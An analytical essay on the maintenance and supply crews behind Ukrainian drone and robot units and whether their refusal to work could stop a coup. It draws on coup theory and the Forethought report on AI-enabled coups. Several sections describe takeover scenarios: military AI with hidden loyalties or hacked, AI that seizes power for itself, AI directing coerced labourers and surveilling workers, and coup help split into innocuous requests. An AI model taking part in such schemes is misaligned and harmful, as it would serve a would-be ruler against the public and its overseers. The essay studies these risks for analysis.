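# Maintenance and supply of autonomous military forces, and whether support crews can stop a coup

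## What keeps a drone force running, and why coups have needed cooperation

Military drones and ground robots (uncrewed vehicles that carry supplies, casualties or weapons) move soldiers away from the fighting. They still need people to charge and repair them, load their software, fit their munitions, drive them to the front and replace the ones that are lost. The support tail of a fighting force is all the people, equipment and supplies that keep it working without themselves fighting. In a drone or robot unit, the people in that tail are the support crew: technicians, battery handlers, munitions specialists, drivers and software staff.

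The work of support crews bears on the old political problem of what stops a small group from taking over a state. The political scientists Powell and Thyne, who keep a record of coup attempts since 1950, define a coup as an illegal and open attempt by soldiers or other state insiders to remove the sitting leader. Some coups have failed because soldiers would not go along with them. An army of machines has fewer soldiers who could refuse, but it still has a support crew.

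Such crews are at work in Ukraine. In *‘We don’t have infantry’*, Livingstone (2026) described frontline units at 50 to 60 percent of their planned strength and sectors where at most twelve fighters held 5 to 10 kilometres of front. Drones, ground robots, sensors, minefields and artillery were doing much of what infantry used to do.

### One drone's working day

A first-person-view (FPV) drone is a small, cheap aircraft that its operator steers through its onboard camera. It usually blows itself up on its target.

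A new drone usually leaves the factory assembled and goes first to a workshop near the front. ArmyInform's *Every drone has its own personality* (2026) describes one such workshop, run by a Ukrainian marine battalion. One soldier there assembles and solders, another looks after radio relays and ground equipment, and a third, call sign Manuti, installs and tests firmware, the software stored in the drone's components that controls its flight and radios. Almost every drone needs some change before the unit can use it. Texty's *From repair to innovation*, an older report on a different workshop, describes how long this work takes. If the soldiers know the manufacturer, testing the video, controls and motors takes up to five minutes, and adjusting settings and fitting parts takes another 15 to 30. The drone is then ready for delivery. If they don't know the manufacturer, they have to drive to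 a field and fly the drones, which takes half a day for 15 or 20 of them.

That shelf is worth remembering. The number of drones on it limits how long a unit could carry on if the workshop stopped.

Maintaining a drone force's batteries is a separate job. Workshops inside Ukrainian drone battalions build new packs and test old ones, according to a Modern War Institute study that draws on interviews with Ukrainian marines in January 2025. Heavy bomber drones need more equipment. The Odessa Journal reports that their crews bring generators, charging stations, large batteries and usually a pickup truck.

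Somebody then has to drive the drones to the front. Ocheret (2026), in *How Ukraine's 'Blyskavka' UAVs Go to War*, rode with a crew that had packed its vehicle with dismantled aircraft, batteries, explosives, food and water. On the last stretch they pointed shotguns out of the windows in case a Russian drone found them. The Blyskavka is a cheap fixed-wing strike drone, and the crew took about three minutes to assemble one after arriving. Their commander laughed at that figure because they still had to handle the firmware, arm the drone and wait.

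Arming drones has become a specialist job in some units. Ukraine's K-2 regiment recruits "spotters", who fit the munition before take-off. Euromaidan Press' *New “spotter” specialists join Ukraine’s drone combat teams after two-week training* (2025) places their role between those of sappers, the army's explosives specialists, and pilots. Spotters work from the same positions as the pilots. In Ocheret's crew, which had no such specialist, two drone operators prepared the bombs while their commander ran the system checks.

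In at least one Ukrainian regiment, the support crew that launches a drone no longer needs to be in the same place as the operators who fly it. In *Inside the Ukrainian drone unit controlling Russian-occupied Crimea’s highways*, Farrell (2026) describes watching a team assemble, test and arm Zozulias, petrol-engined attack drones the size of a small car. The team lifted them one by one onto a catapult and took cover in a dugout. Operators who could be anywhere in Ukraine then flew the drones over satellite internet.

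After a flight, a drone is either lost or needs servicing. An FPV drone destroys itself when it hits its target. Others are lost to electronic warfare, the jamming or deceiving of the radio and satellite signals that drones depend on. An analyst with a Ukrainian National Guard unit, call sign Alex, explained in C4ISRNET's *Of fiber optics and FPVs* (2025) that he collects data on lost flights over long periods and looks for patterns to find out why they failed. Technicians repair drones that survive, and the Ukrainian Ground Forces' job advertisement *Technician-Engineer, FPV Drones* lists restoring drones after use or damage among the duties. The engineer in Texty's workshop found and fixed a video fault in an hour, whereas sending the batch back to its maker would have taken two days one way. Heavy drones with serious faults do go back to the maker.

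Replacing drones extends the support tail furthest. Matlack, Schwartz and Gill (2025) report in *Ukraine’s Drone Ecosystem and the Defence of Europe* that soldering a single FPV drone takes up to 45 minutes, and a drone pilot they interviewed said his unit needed hundreds a week. At 45 minutes each, 200 drones take 150 hours to solder. Civilians do much of this work, some of them in garages, so part of the support tail lies outside the army and its chain of command.

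### What autonomy takes away

An autonomous force here means armed machines that carry out missions without an operator steering each one. Ukraine has parts of such a force. The company Swarmer sells software that lets several drones divide up an attack among themselves. The software cuts the team that runs a mission from nine people to three (a planner, a navigator and an operator), according to Cherevko (2025), *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets*, which summarises The Wall Street Journal. Swarmer's stated goal is to replace all drone operators, according to Kryzhanivska (2026), *Drone warfare in Ukraine*.

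Even if software lets one operator control many drones, people still have to store, charge, transport, arm and repair them. Serhii Kupriienko, chief executive of the drone software company Swarmer, says in Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian drone swarm startup Swarmer raises $18 mn* (2025) that one operator could control twenty drones or more, but that "each drone requires a team that will carry it, prepare it, check it", which limits the scale. Because he sells the software, he has reason to exaggerate what it can do, so his admission that drones need crews is more credible than his figure of twenty. The British defence institute RUSI is also cautious about that figure. According to its *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, today's "swarms" are better described as one operator running several machines, and nobody has used them on a meaningful scale on Ukraine's battlefields.

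Operators do a lot besides flying, so if software replaces them, someone else has to do that other work. Alex wants his pilots to be partly engineers, able to get a crashed drone into the air again from a forward position, and Ocheret's operators assembled and armed their own aircraft. But better software also means fewer drones per target. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that drones with autonomous navigation often need one or two attempts where eight or nine used to be normal. With Texty's preparation times, that would cut the bench work behind one strike from roughly three to five hours to little more than an hour at most. This assumes the more autonomous drone takes no longer to prepare, which may well be wrong. Autonomy therefore leaves every step of the support work in place, but people have to do it less often.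 Non-flying posts already outnumber pilots' posts by about two to one in the recruiting that Kyiv Post's *So Where Does Ukraine Get So Many ‘Ace’ Drone Pilots From?* describes.

### Why plotters need other people

Coup leaders need some units to arrest the president, occupy the ministries and hold the broadcaster, and they need the rest of the armed forces to stand aside. A few battalions have been enough to carry out a coup when they could keep other forces from intervening, according to Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). The paper also argues that advanced AI could remove the need for human supporters altogether.

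The rest of the army is usually far stronger than the plotters, so it is less obvious why it should stand aside. Naunihal Singh, a political scientist at the US Naval War College, argued in his book *Seizing Power* (2014) that a coup is a coordination game. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* gives his definition of the term as a situation where "each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing". He rejected the views that a coup is a battle, which the stronger side wins, or a kind of election among soldiers, which the more popular side wins. An officer who picks the losing side is in great danger, and an army that splits evenly may start a civil war. Each officer therefore backs the side he expects to win, and his expectation depends on what he thinks his fellow officers expect.

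Singh models this as a "battle of the sexes", a standard game in game theory, as The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* explains. In an example with invented numbers, two officers each command a unit, and one likes the coup while the other is loyal to the government. If they choose different sides, they fight and both get 0. If both join the coup, the sympathiser gets 2 and the loyalist gets 1. If both defend the government, the loyalist gets 2 and the sympathiser gets 1. If *p* is the probability that an officer assigns to the other one joining, the loyalist expects *p* from joining and 2(1 − *p*) from resisting, so he joins when *p* is above two-thirds. The sympathiser expects 2*p* from joining and 1 − *p* from staying loyal, so he stays loyal when *p* is below one-third. The officers' own politics determine their choices only when *p* is between one-third and two-thirds.

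This is why coup plotters head for the radio station, and why it helps them to announce that the coup has already succeeded. Singh calls this "making a fact", as quoted in *Seizing Power*, Sutton's (2016) review of Singh's book.

Singh's evidence is a statistical study of every known coup attempt from 1950 to 2000 and, according to Marginal Revolution's *Are military coups based on popular opinion?* (2016), some 300 hours of interviews with participants in ten attempts in Ghana. Most of the officers told him that their political beliefs had little to do with the side they took. His most relevant case here is the Soviet coup attempt of August 1991, in which the plotters had the senior commanders and a much larger force than Boris Yeltsin's camp. Yeltsin's camp spread word that soldiers were deserting the plotters in great numbers. According to *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*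 (Orbach, 2017), the plotters called off the attack on parliament at the last moment because they had become almost certain that their troops would disobey.

Orbach thinks Singh leaves out too much. Ideology mattered a great deal in Germany in July 1944, when both sides assumed that soldiers would not follow the conspirators while Hitler was alive, whatever anyone announced. It also mattered a great deal in Tokyo in February 1936, when the rebels had a fair chance until the emperor, whom they regarded as divine, ordered the army to put them down. And in Turkey in 2016 the plotters followed Singh's theory by seizing a television station and broadcasting their statement, but still lost. Sutton objects to Singh's explanation of why coups by senior officers succeed more often. Singh attributes this to credibility, but generals also command more firepower, so the battle theory explains the same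 correlation. These are fair objections to Singh's account of how officers choose sides, but they weaken much less the point that plotters depend on that choice.

Sutton also notes that the theory assumes officers on both sides care more about avoiding bloodshed within the army than about getting their way. One reason Singh's interviewees gave was that they would not sacrifice their subordinates' lives for a lost cause. A commander whose subordinates are machines has no such lives to lose, so he probably has less reason to avoid a fight, though he may still hesitate to kill the people on the other side.

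### Refusing, waiting and changing sides

Soldiers can withhold cooperation from a coup in several ways. They can refuse to fire, which takes only their own unit out of the plotters' hands. They can stay neutral in barracks until somebody wins. Or they can change sides and bring their weapons with them. In Democracy Paradox's *Naunihal Singh on the Myth of the Coup Contagion* (2022), Singh says that protest movements often succeed partly because the military will not fire on the crowd and partly because it is willing to push the leader out, and these are separate decisions. During the 1936 coup attempt in Tokyo, undecided officers waited at first, then senior allies withdrew their backing, and then some of the rebels' own men deserted, all within four days.

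Staying neutral in a coup is harder for a drone technician than for an infantry battalion. The battalion can stay out by doing nothing, but a technician who carries on as normal, charging batteries and putting drones on the shelf, helps whoever commands the drones. To be neutral in any useful sense he has to stop work, and people will notice. Changing sides is harder still, because he brings no weapons with him unless the drones will obey someone new.

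Political scientists call a person or group whose refusal is enough to stop an action a veto player. The emperor was one in 1936. A single rifleman almost never is, because another can fire in his place. For a group to hold a veto, the action has to depend on its work, its members have to refuse more or less together, and the leaders must be unable to replace them in time. Support crews may fall short on any of these conditions. In Capozza's model of coups in *When Coups Win*, weight comes from arms, command and proximity, and numbers alone add nothing. Technicians handle the arms every day, but most of them have nobody under their command.

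How much time coup leaders have depends on whether they are seizing power or holding it. Seizure takes hours or days, while holding means keeping control for months or years afterwards. Powell and Thyne count a coup as successful once the perpetrators have held power for seven days. That is a sensible rule for a dataset, but a ruler needs to stay in power much longer. Paul-Henri Damiba's coup in Burkina Faso in January 2022 met the seven-day threshold, but other officers overthrew him that September.

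Seizing a country and holding it require different amounts of support work. A seizure could perhaps rely on drones already in stock and batteries charged the day before, in which case a technician who refused to work on the morning of the coup would be too late to stop it. Holding the country uses up those stocks. Attrition is the rate at which a force loses machines to enemy action, jamming, accidents and wear. It lowers readiness, the share of machines that could carry out a mission now, and only continued work restores it. So the support crew might matter little in the first week and a great deal by the third month. If machines replace soldiers, whether the people who maintain them inherit the soldiers' power to stop a coup by refusing may therefore depend on how long the force has to keep operating.

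## The view that support crews remain a check on power

Sceptics doubt that machines can free a ruler from needing other people. Their case starts with Gene Sharp, an American political scientist who studied nonviolent resistance. Sharp (2013), in *How Nonviolent Struggle Works*, a condensed version of his 1973 book on the subject, contrasts two views of power. In the "monolithic" view, power comes from the few people at the top, and everyone else depends on them. In the "social" view, which is Sharp's own, rulers have no power of their own and rely on the continued cooperation of everyone else, which may stop.

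Sharp lists six sources of a ruler's power: authority, the number of people who cooperate, their skills and knowledge, their habits and beliefs about obedience, material resources, and sanctions (punishments). Skills count according to how much the ruler needs them. All six sources depend on obedience, so *Gene Sharp's Theory of Power* calls this the "consent theory of power". In Sharp's sense, someone who obeys out of fear still consents, because he has decided to obey. If guards drag him to jail, he hasn't obeyed. Physical force alone can't make him do his job. Sharp gives the example of a ditch, which stays undug even if the ruler shoots the men who refused to dig it.

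A ruler can try to frighten other people into doing a support crew's work, but usually needs police or soldiers to make the threats, and they can refuse too. According to *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on the risks of gradual AI development, a government can't antagonise its security forces too much, and their members can refuse particular orders, but AI could weaken both restraints. The passage doesn't discuss the people who would maintain the machines that replaced soldiers and police.

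### From soldiers to technicians

In *The Anti-Coup*, Sharp and Jenkins applied the theory to coups. They point out that plotters who seize a railway yard get no trains unless the railway workers run them. Plotters also need judges, civil servants, police, and technicians to obey them. But the technicians appear in a sentence about journalists, broadcasters and printers, and few authors have asked what the theory implies for a coup with drones or robots. The argument about drone technicians is therefore a reconstruction from Sharp's premises. Armed machines need continual work, the work needs skill, and skilled people can refuse to do it, so a ruler who relies on the machines still has to win those people over.

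Ground robots probably need even more work than small drones do. Jack Watling, a land warfare specialist at RUSI, has watched trials of them in Britain and the United States. In *Automation Does Not Lead to Leaner Land Forces*, Watling (2024) writes that an ordinary machine-gun platoon can keep its weapons running with the help of one armourer, while a platoon of robot machine guns also has drive trains, power packs, sensors, radios and software to maintain. A robot with a broken drive train is too heavy to lift, so the battalion needs a recovery vehicle, which needs its own crew and maintenance. In the trials, some autonomous vehicles drove into soft ground and got stuck. Newer ones may do this less often, but their tracks and batteries still wear out.

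Watling also doubts that the fitter who looks after the tracks could debug the software. This helps the sceptics' case. If a robot needs both working tracks and working software, either the fitters or the programmers can keep it out of service without the other group's help, so the plotters have to keep both groups at work.

Technicians can also withhold their skill without openly refusing. When French generals in Algeria rebelled against President de Gaulle in April 1961, loyal pilots flew two-thirds of the transport planes out of the country, Sharp and Jenkins report, and others pretended that their aircraft had mechanical failures. Soldiers stayed in barracks, and orders and files went missing. The revolt collapsed within four days. Ten million workers in France had also joined a symbolic general strike, and de Gaulle had forbidden soldiers by radio to obey the rebels, so it's hard to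 tell how much the missing planes mattered. But pretending that a machine is broken suits a drone technician well, because a commander who can't test the drone himself can't easily find out whether the technician is telling the truth. Technicians have sometimes openly changed sides, as some in Iran's air force did in 1979.

The sceptics' best argument starts from Sharp's claim that people have more control over a ruler the more he depends on them. A ruler who replaces 100,000 soldiers with machines no longer has to worry about the soldiers, but he depends much more on the technicians who keep the machines running. On this reasoning, automation transfers the soldiers' power to the technicians. But a ruler may be able to win the technicians over with money alone. Sharp himself thinks that a ruler's officials and agents obey mainly from moral obligation and self-interest. If technicians would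 stop work over unpaid wages but not over a coup, their bargaining power would not protect anyone from the coup.

### Machines that break down

Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers self-driving cars and robots, also thinks that machines will keep needing people, but his argument doesn't rest on a theory of power. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate in the magazine Asterisk, he and Ajeya Cotra of the AI research organisation METR discussed when AI systems might become self-sufficient. Self-sufficient AI could run its own mines, factories, power plants and robots, and could keep growing in number if every human died. Lee sees less than a 10 percent chance of this happening within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he gives a 10 to 20 percent chance that it never happens. Cotra thinks it is more likely than not within ten years.

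Lee's main reason is that a machine can work well in a demonstration and still be far from working cheaply for years. Six years before the debate, he went to see Starship's delivery robots, which carry lunch along pavements, and wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but the robots still aren't everywhere. Lee isn't sure exactly why, but he suspects that repairs and maintenance labour used up thin profit margins. Waymo's driverless cars also spread slowly. Their software handled 99 percent of cases correctly about ten years ago, but it was very hard to predict when it would reach 99.99 percent.

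Military forecasters have been too optimistic in the same way. *Ghost in the Machine* (2025), an article in the Texas National Security Review, cites a British intelligence analyst's mistaken prediction in 2017 that the US military would have more combat robots than human soldiers by 2025.

Lee thinks humanoid robots have the same trouble with repairs. If a robot's elbow motor wears out after a week and it has to go back to the factory, it won't be worth buying, however well it worked. Even once a prototype has all the abilities of a person, he expects it to take another 10 to 20 years to reach 100 million or more robots that are cheap and easy to repair. Until then, companies will mostly use simpler machines that do 95 to 99 percent of a job and hire a person on site for the rest. If a mine in Chile has one task that robots can't do, for example, somebody has to be there to do it. Lee's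 rough guess is that tens of millions of people would have such jobs. He also points to tacit knowledge, the know-how that nobody has written down. If everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, restarting the chip factories might take decades.

Neither debater was talking about coups, and Lee's argument is somewhat weaker when applied to them. His evidence comes from businesses that have to make a profit, and a ruler who is fighting to survive will pay for repairs that a lunch-delivery company can't afford. Wear hardly matters for an FPV drone, which only has to work once. The argument applies better to heavy bomber drones and ground robots, and best to the robots that would have to replace the technicians. Lee also concedes that if a society needed only a thousand humanoid bodies, AI could get by with robots that broke down once a week,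 by constantly repairing or replacing them, and a coup force is much closer in size to a thousand machines than to a whole economy.

His point about the last one percent holds up better. A charging depot where machines do nearly everything still needs somebody there when a connector jams, so a ruler with 40 depots needs somebody at each.

Lee also accepts that an AI could run a society through people who wear cameras and earpieces and do exactly what it tells them. He thinks this will be possible a decade or more before robots can do everything people do at a reasonable cost. This is a problem for the sceptics, because workers who only follow instructions need little skill and are easy for a ruler to replace. Lee doesn't think people would put up with it, but adds, "I hope they wouldn't". He gives no reason for that hope, and delivery drivers and warehouse workers already take instructions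 from software all day. He would revise his timeline for robots if humanoid ones began to spread quickly, even ones with poor hands.

### Controlling people and land

An essay from the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, argues that armies will go on needing people and that an "army of none" can't win. It gives three reasons. First, drones can destroy targets, but political control means controlling people and occupying land, which takes soldiers. Second, experienced soldiers have better judgement than software. Third, wars are contests of national will, which machines can't supply.

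The claim about control is the strongest of the three. *Ghost in the Machine* notes that the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev used about 600,000 soldiers to subdue Czechoslovakia in 1968. That was four times as many as Russia sent into Ukraine at the start of its 2022 invasion, though Ukraine is roughly five times as large as Czechoslovakia was. The article also cites the American general Matthew Ridgway, who warned in the 1950s that relying on air and naval forces could leave a gap in control on the ground that only large numbers of foot soldiers could fill.

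These arguments are about war between states. In a coup, the country already has police, courts and civil servants, and plotters normally plan to keep them in place and give them orders, as Sharp and Jenkins note. So the people who matter most for controlling the population are the ones who check papers and make arrests. This supports the general claim that rulers need people, but gives little support to the claim about drone technicians. That claim is stronger if the police refuse and machines have to patrol in their place, because the machines then run every day and the support crew has far more to do.

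The other two reasons, national will and judgement, matter less in a coup. Plotters don't need national will as long as the public stays passive. On judgement, the Hoover Institution essay points out that drones in Ukraine still have operators. But armies may have used operators because they were cheaper than good software, and software such as Swarmer's now does part of their work.

### What the view has to assume

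Sharp (1990), in *The Role of Power in Nonviolent Struggle*, wrote that refusal works only if it is widespread and people keep it up while the ruler punishes them. They also need organisations of their own, or he can deal with them one by one, and their refusal hurts him only as far as he depends on them. Support crews can stop a coup only if they are large, are hard to replace, know what the machines are for, can act together, and are needed by the plotters soon. This list is a reconstruction, but most of it follows from Sharp's conditions.

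The number of support workers matters because a ruler can bribe or guard 50 people much more easily than 50,000. Lee's figure of tens of millions doesn't apply here, because it is for sustaining a whole AI civilisation, while a plotter can buy batteries and motors from an economy that is still running. Even a large crew is not a sufficient check if new people can learn the work quickly. In Sharp's example, workers who refuse to dig a ditch can delay it only until the ruler finds other diggers. Ukraine's spotters learn their job in two weeks, but an engineer who can trace a video fault probably needs much longer.

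Technicians also have to know that they are helping a coup in order to refuse. Someone who charges batteries for what he believes is an exercise has no reason to stop. Plotters can keep him ignorant through compartmentalization, dividing the work so that each worker knows only his own part and not the purpose of the whole. This works best before and during the seizure of power, because once the plotters have announced a new government, the technicians know whom they are working for.

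Acting together may be the hardest condition to meet. A technician who refuses alone loses his job or worse, and the drones still fly. Technicians face the same coordination problem as Singh's officers, but have no radio station to broadcast from. Three soldiers who share a workshop can easily agree among themselves, but they may never have met the technicians of the next battalion or the civilians who solder drones in garages. Lee's one percent makes coordination harder because it leaves a few people at each of many sites. Sharp looked to independent bodies, such as occupational groups and voluntary organisations, to organise collective action, and support crews would need something similar.

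The effect of a strike by the support crew depends on how long the force's stores last and how quickly the plotters can replace the crew. Suppose the force can run for *S* days on its stores, and the plotters need *R* days to find and train new technicians. If the whole crew stops work on the first day, the force runs short only if *R* is greater than *S*, and then for *R* − *S* days. If replacing the crew takes two weeks, ten days of stores would leave a shortage of four days, and three weeks of stores would leave none. Sharp and Jenkins say that successful coups take at most 48 hours, so the sceptics have to rely on shortages in the period afterwards, when the plotters are still consolidating their control. Plotters could also bring *R* close to zero by training loyal replacements beforehand, but more people would then know that something was going on, which would threaten the secrecy a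 coup depends on.

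## The view that support crews will not stop a coup

Plotters who train spare technicians risk a leak. Robots that could do the technicians' work would remove that risk, and some researchers expect advanced AI to make such robots possible. In Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe in detail how a coup by machines might go. They don't discuss repair or upkeep, so the case that support crews will not stop a coup rests on what they and others say about soldiers, strikers and drone operators.

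Support crews may fail to stop a coup for three reasons. Machines may do the support work themselves, the coup may be over before that work matters, and a small unarmed workforce may be easier to command than an army. A ruler doesn't need all three to be true, so sceptics of this view have to answer each one.

### Robots that do the support work

The Forethought researchers write about AI that is better than the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking. They assume that it is also "able to perform physical as well as cognitive work" and can control robots that replace soldiers and manual labourers. If they are right, robots could charge the batteries, change the motors and drive the trucks, so no support crew would be left to refuse. Strikes would also lose their force, because a ruler could replace the strikers. He could eventually replace even the people who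 had helped him take power.

Their report describes four ways to stage a coup with military AI. In three of them, the plotter takes over machines that the state's armed forces already use. The machines may obey one leader's orders, someone may have hidden a loyalty in their software, or the plotter may hack them. The fourth is to build a new force in secret, and the assumption about physical work matters most here. The researchers accept that building a serious force today takes many people a long time, which makes secrecy virtually impossible. They therefore agree with the sceptics that workers are a check at present, if only because they would notice and talk.

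In one of their scenarios, the head of an AI company replaces his whole staff with robots and orders the robots to build an army of tiny drones. Thousands of these drones then patrol the capital. They have to keep landing for fresh batteries, so the force needs a lot of support work, and robots have to do all of it.

The evidence for the assumption is weak. The researchers cite Benjamin Todd's estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run and that mass production could bring this below $1. They concede that robots need significant technological progress before they can match people at every task. A low hourly cost helps only if the robot can do the repairs, such as removing a cracked connector from its socket.

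Davidson later called the idea of robots replacing soldiers one for one "just a simplification" in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview from August 2025. He expects hundreds of AI systems to run hundreds of kinds of equipment, and he argued that this variety would make it hard for a company to keep secret control over them. Variety also makes maintenance harder, because a robot mechanic would need the parts, tools and know-how for hundreds of kinds of machines.

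If the assumption fails, and AI can do nearly all the mental work but little physical work, software would replace pilots, planners and programmers, but people would still have to plug in the batteries. A ruler would no longer need soldiers but would still need technicians, which is the situation the sceptics describe.

Other workers would also regain leverage. Davidson told the podcast 80,000 Hours that if only the military ran on AI, a coup in the United States would still cause uproar and bring the country to a halt. He thinks a ruler could overcome this by using machines to fire on protesters, which human soldiers might refuse to do, and by replacing strikers with AI and robots. Replacing strikers requires the same assumption about physical work. Shooting striking technicians would not get the machines' batteries charged.

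The order in which AI takes over different jobs therefore matters a great deal. If it can fly a drone ten years before it can repair one, rulers will depend on technicians more than ever for that decade. The Forethought researchers think the gap could be short, because once AI can do research on AI software and hardware, progress may speed up so much that many new abilities arrive at around the same time.

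### A coup that is over before anything breaks

A few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup. In a conversation with 80,000 Hours, Davidson guessed that "maybe as few as just 10,000 drones" could seize the key targets and intimidate the key people, if the AI was also good at building alliances and making the force look stronger than it was. He didn't say what kind of drone he meant or give a calculation for the number.

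Davidson gave his reasoning more fully to AXRP. Following Singh's theory of coups, he thinks a tenth of the military can be enough if the rest believe it has already won. Machines could make this easier. If 10 percent of them are secretly loyal to the plotter and the other 90 percent have instructions to do nothing in a constitutional crisis, the plotter doesn't have to persuade anyone to stay in barracks.

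Technicians could finish most of the work for such a force before the coup began. If Davidson's 10,000 drones were small and each took 20 to 35 minutes to test and adjust, as in Texty's workshop near the Ukrainian front, the job would take 3,300 to 5,800 hours, or about four to seven eight-hour days for a hundred technicians. If the drones belonged to the state's own armed forces, this would be ordinary work that nobody would have a reason to refuse.

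So the argument from speed is strong for seizing power but much weaker for holding it. Speed gets a ruler through the first days, but after that he needs either robots that can do the work or people willing to do it. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that gave way to a more democratic one because people in many parts of society were so dissatisfied that they would no longer cooperate. He thinks powerful AI would change this because a ruler could replace those people, but that argument depends on replacement rather than speed.

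But the first days could last longer than the war in Ukraine suggests. Davidson points out that someone who controls an automated military might never have to use it, as long as his opponents know that he could. Drones in storage don't get shot down or jammed, so a stock that would last a week at the front might last for months. The threat works only while people believe that the drones can fly. The technicians know how many can, and if they reveal that half are broken, the threat loses much of its force without anyone going on strike.

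A coup can escape the support crew's refusal by being very slow as well as by being very quick. In what Davidson calls an executive coup, a head of state already in office removes the checks on his power one by one, as happened in Venezuela. Davidson worries that military robots might obey the head of state as commander-in-chief, and that this might even be legal. Such a coup takes years, so the machines would need constant repair and the support crew would have many chances to refuse. But they might never see a reason to, because no new government takes power and they work for the same president as the year before.

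### A workforce that is easier to command

The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues argue that leaders survive by satisfying a "winning coalition", the people whose support keeps them in office. Heather Roff, who researches autonomous weapons, applied this idea to machines in a 2016 essay on the political science blog Duck of Minerva. Dictators have always needed people to terrorise the population, and those people want money and status and may turn against the dictator. Autonomous weapons do not need to be paid, and Roff argued that a leader with enough of them could frighten the members of his coalition instead of buying their support.

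She accepted the objection that rulers also need large bureaucracies, whose staff expect something in return. But she replied that every known system of oppression has depended on human enforcers, so the past may be a poor guide to one that doesn't. She also granted that people might eventually rise up against constant surveillance and terror. Her essay leaves out the people who keep the weapons working, and they might ask for more pay.

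A reader's comment under the essay gives a better answer, because it doesn't require machines to replace everybody. The reader imagined riot-control robots that still needed a lot of remote human supervision. There would be fewer operators than the riot police they replaced, and their superiors could use digital records to see what each of them did. The operators would also be less willing to die in a fight. The ruler would still depend on them, but they would work in a small number of places, where "a few armed loyalists could manage many unarmed remote operators".

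Most of this also applies to support crews. Technicians are fewer than the soldiers they replace, many of them would be unarmed, and software can log every battery they charge and every firmware update they load. Location is the exception, because a technician has to be where the machines are, while an operator can work anywhere with a good connection. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2,000 operators work in two buildings and 2,000 technicians work at 40 depots. With three shifts of guards, 20 per building and five per depot, guarding the operators takes 120 people and guarding the technicians takes 600.

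Those 600 guards could refuse orders too, so some risk of disloyalty remains. But finding 600 loyal guards is far easier than keeping an army of 100,000 loyal. The ruler can also afford to pay technicians generously. Ignoring the price of the machines, the wages of 100,000 soldiers would pay 2,000 technicians fifty times as much each. This seriously weakens the sceptics' argument that automation gives the soldiers' power to the technicians, who might well use their bargaining power to get rich rather than to stop a coup.

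Guards can keep a technician at work, but they can't easily tell whether he has repaired a drone or sabotaged it, and AI might be able to. Davidson suggested to 80,000 Hours that a million drones could follow individuals around and make sure they were doing their jobs, and that AI might make lie detection possible. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, added that people who think resistance is hopeless have more reason to keep working even if they would like to strike. Singh's logic about officers applies here to workers. The drones would still depend on the technicians who charge them, but technicians could only use this to stop the surveillance if many of them quit work at once, and the surveillance makes that harder to organise.

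### Hands without expertise

Guards are of little use if the few people who know how to do the work would rather go to prison than do it. Ajeya Cotra drew a distinction that may offer a way round this in her debate with Lee on self-sufficient AI, separating the number of people an AI system needs from how much those people need to know. She raised the idea, which Lee accepted, of people who follow an AI's instructions through cameras and earpieces. A thousand of them doing unskilled physical work might be enough to keep an AI going, she suggested, since the AI would have the expertise.

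Cotra forecasts that in ten years even human manual labor will be unnecessary, partly because manufacturers, as she understands it, already build thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year. She believes that software limits these robots more than hardware does. In response to Lee's point about tacit knowledge, she argues that companies will train AI on it wherever that is profitable, and that a sufficiently intelligent AI could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

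Directed labour doesn't need good robots, so it matters for a coup even if Cotra's forecast is wrong. It shortens the time a ruler needs to replace a crew on strike. If an AI can look at a faulty circuit board through a camera and tell a conscript which part to swap, the ruler can replace a trained engineer with a conscript, whom he could have by the next morning. The AI could also use the camera to check the conscript's work, which an armed guard can't do.

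AI instruction has limits. Soldering takes practice even with guidance, and a beginner's mistakes are acceptable when fixing a loose propeller but not when handling explosives. The ruler would also need an AI that would give the instructions. The Forethought researchers want developers to train AI systems not to assist coups, and they want several independent companies to supply the military's AI. But they admit that an AI may be unable to recognise this kind of misuse from a single session. For example, a request for help changing a motor would look harmless, because most such requests are.

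The number of people needed still matters. Cotra thinks it matters greatly whether AI needs a million people, 100,000, 10,000 or 1,000, because at the lower end "a small number of coerced people or willing defectors" could be enough. She had in mind AI systems that seize power for themselves, and she guesses that tens of millions of people keep today's AI running. A ruler with a drone force has far less to maintain, so he may already be near the bottom of her range.

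### Where the two sides disagree on the facts

Whether support crews can stop a coup may depend most on whether machines can do their work. If robots can charge, repair and load other robots without help, technicians can't stop a coup by refusing to work. Otherwise, it depends on how many people the force needs and how widely they are scattered.

The two sides also differ on how long a force can operate after its crew stops work. Davidson's 10,000 drones need to work for only a few days to seize a capital, but a ruler who uses machines to patrol it every night will find out within weeks whether he can do without his technicians. How soon depends on the type of machine and how often he uses it.

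The remaining questions are whether technicians would obey and whether a ruler could replace those who refused. The argument from control depends on technicians doing as they are told if they are unarmed, well paid and closely watched, while sceptics expect at least some of them to refuse or to sabotage the machines. The behaviour of technicians in past coups and revolutions is evidence on this point. Even if a whole crew refused, it couldn't stop a ruler who found enough replacements who were willing to do the work or didn't know what it was for.

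## How many people a drone unit needs

Some published staffing figures for drones cover everyone in a country's drone units, while others cover only the crew beside one aircraft. Most leave out people the aircraft couldn't fly without. Matlack and Gill (2026), in *Teaching the humans in the loop*, call the manning of unmanned systems "chronically under-researched", but the war in Ukraine gives enough evidence for a rough estimate.

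### Technicians in the workshop

The clearest figure for technical staff comes from Jorge Rivero, the retired US Marine who wrote the Modern War Institute study based on interviews with Ukrainian marines. He reports that a drone battalion's workshop has ten to twelve specialists. They diagnose faults, repair and upgrade aircraft, 3D-print spare parts and look after the batteries. Its engineers also adapt munitions for drones to carry. When Russian forces jam a frequency, the pilots tell the workshop, which can adapt the drones within hours. The workshop spares the pilots, who already fly several missions a day, this extra work.

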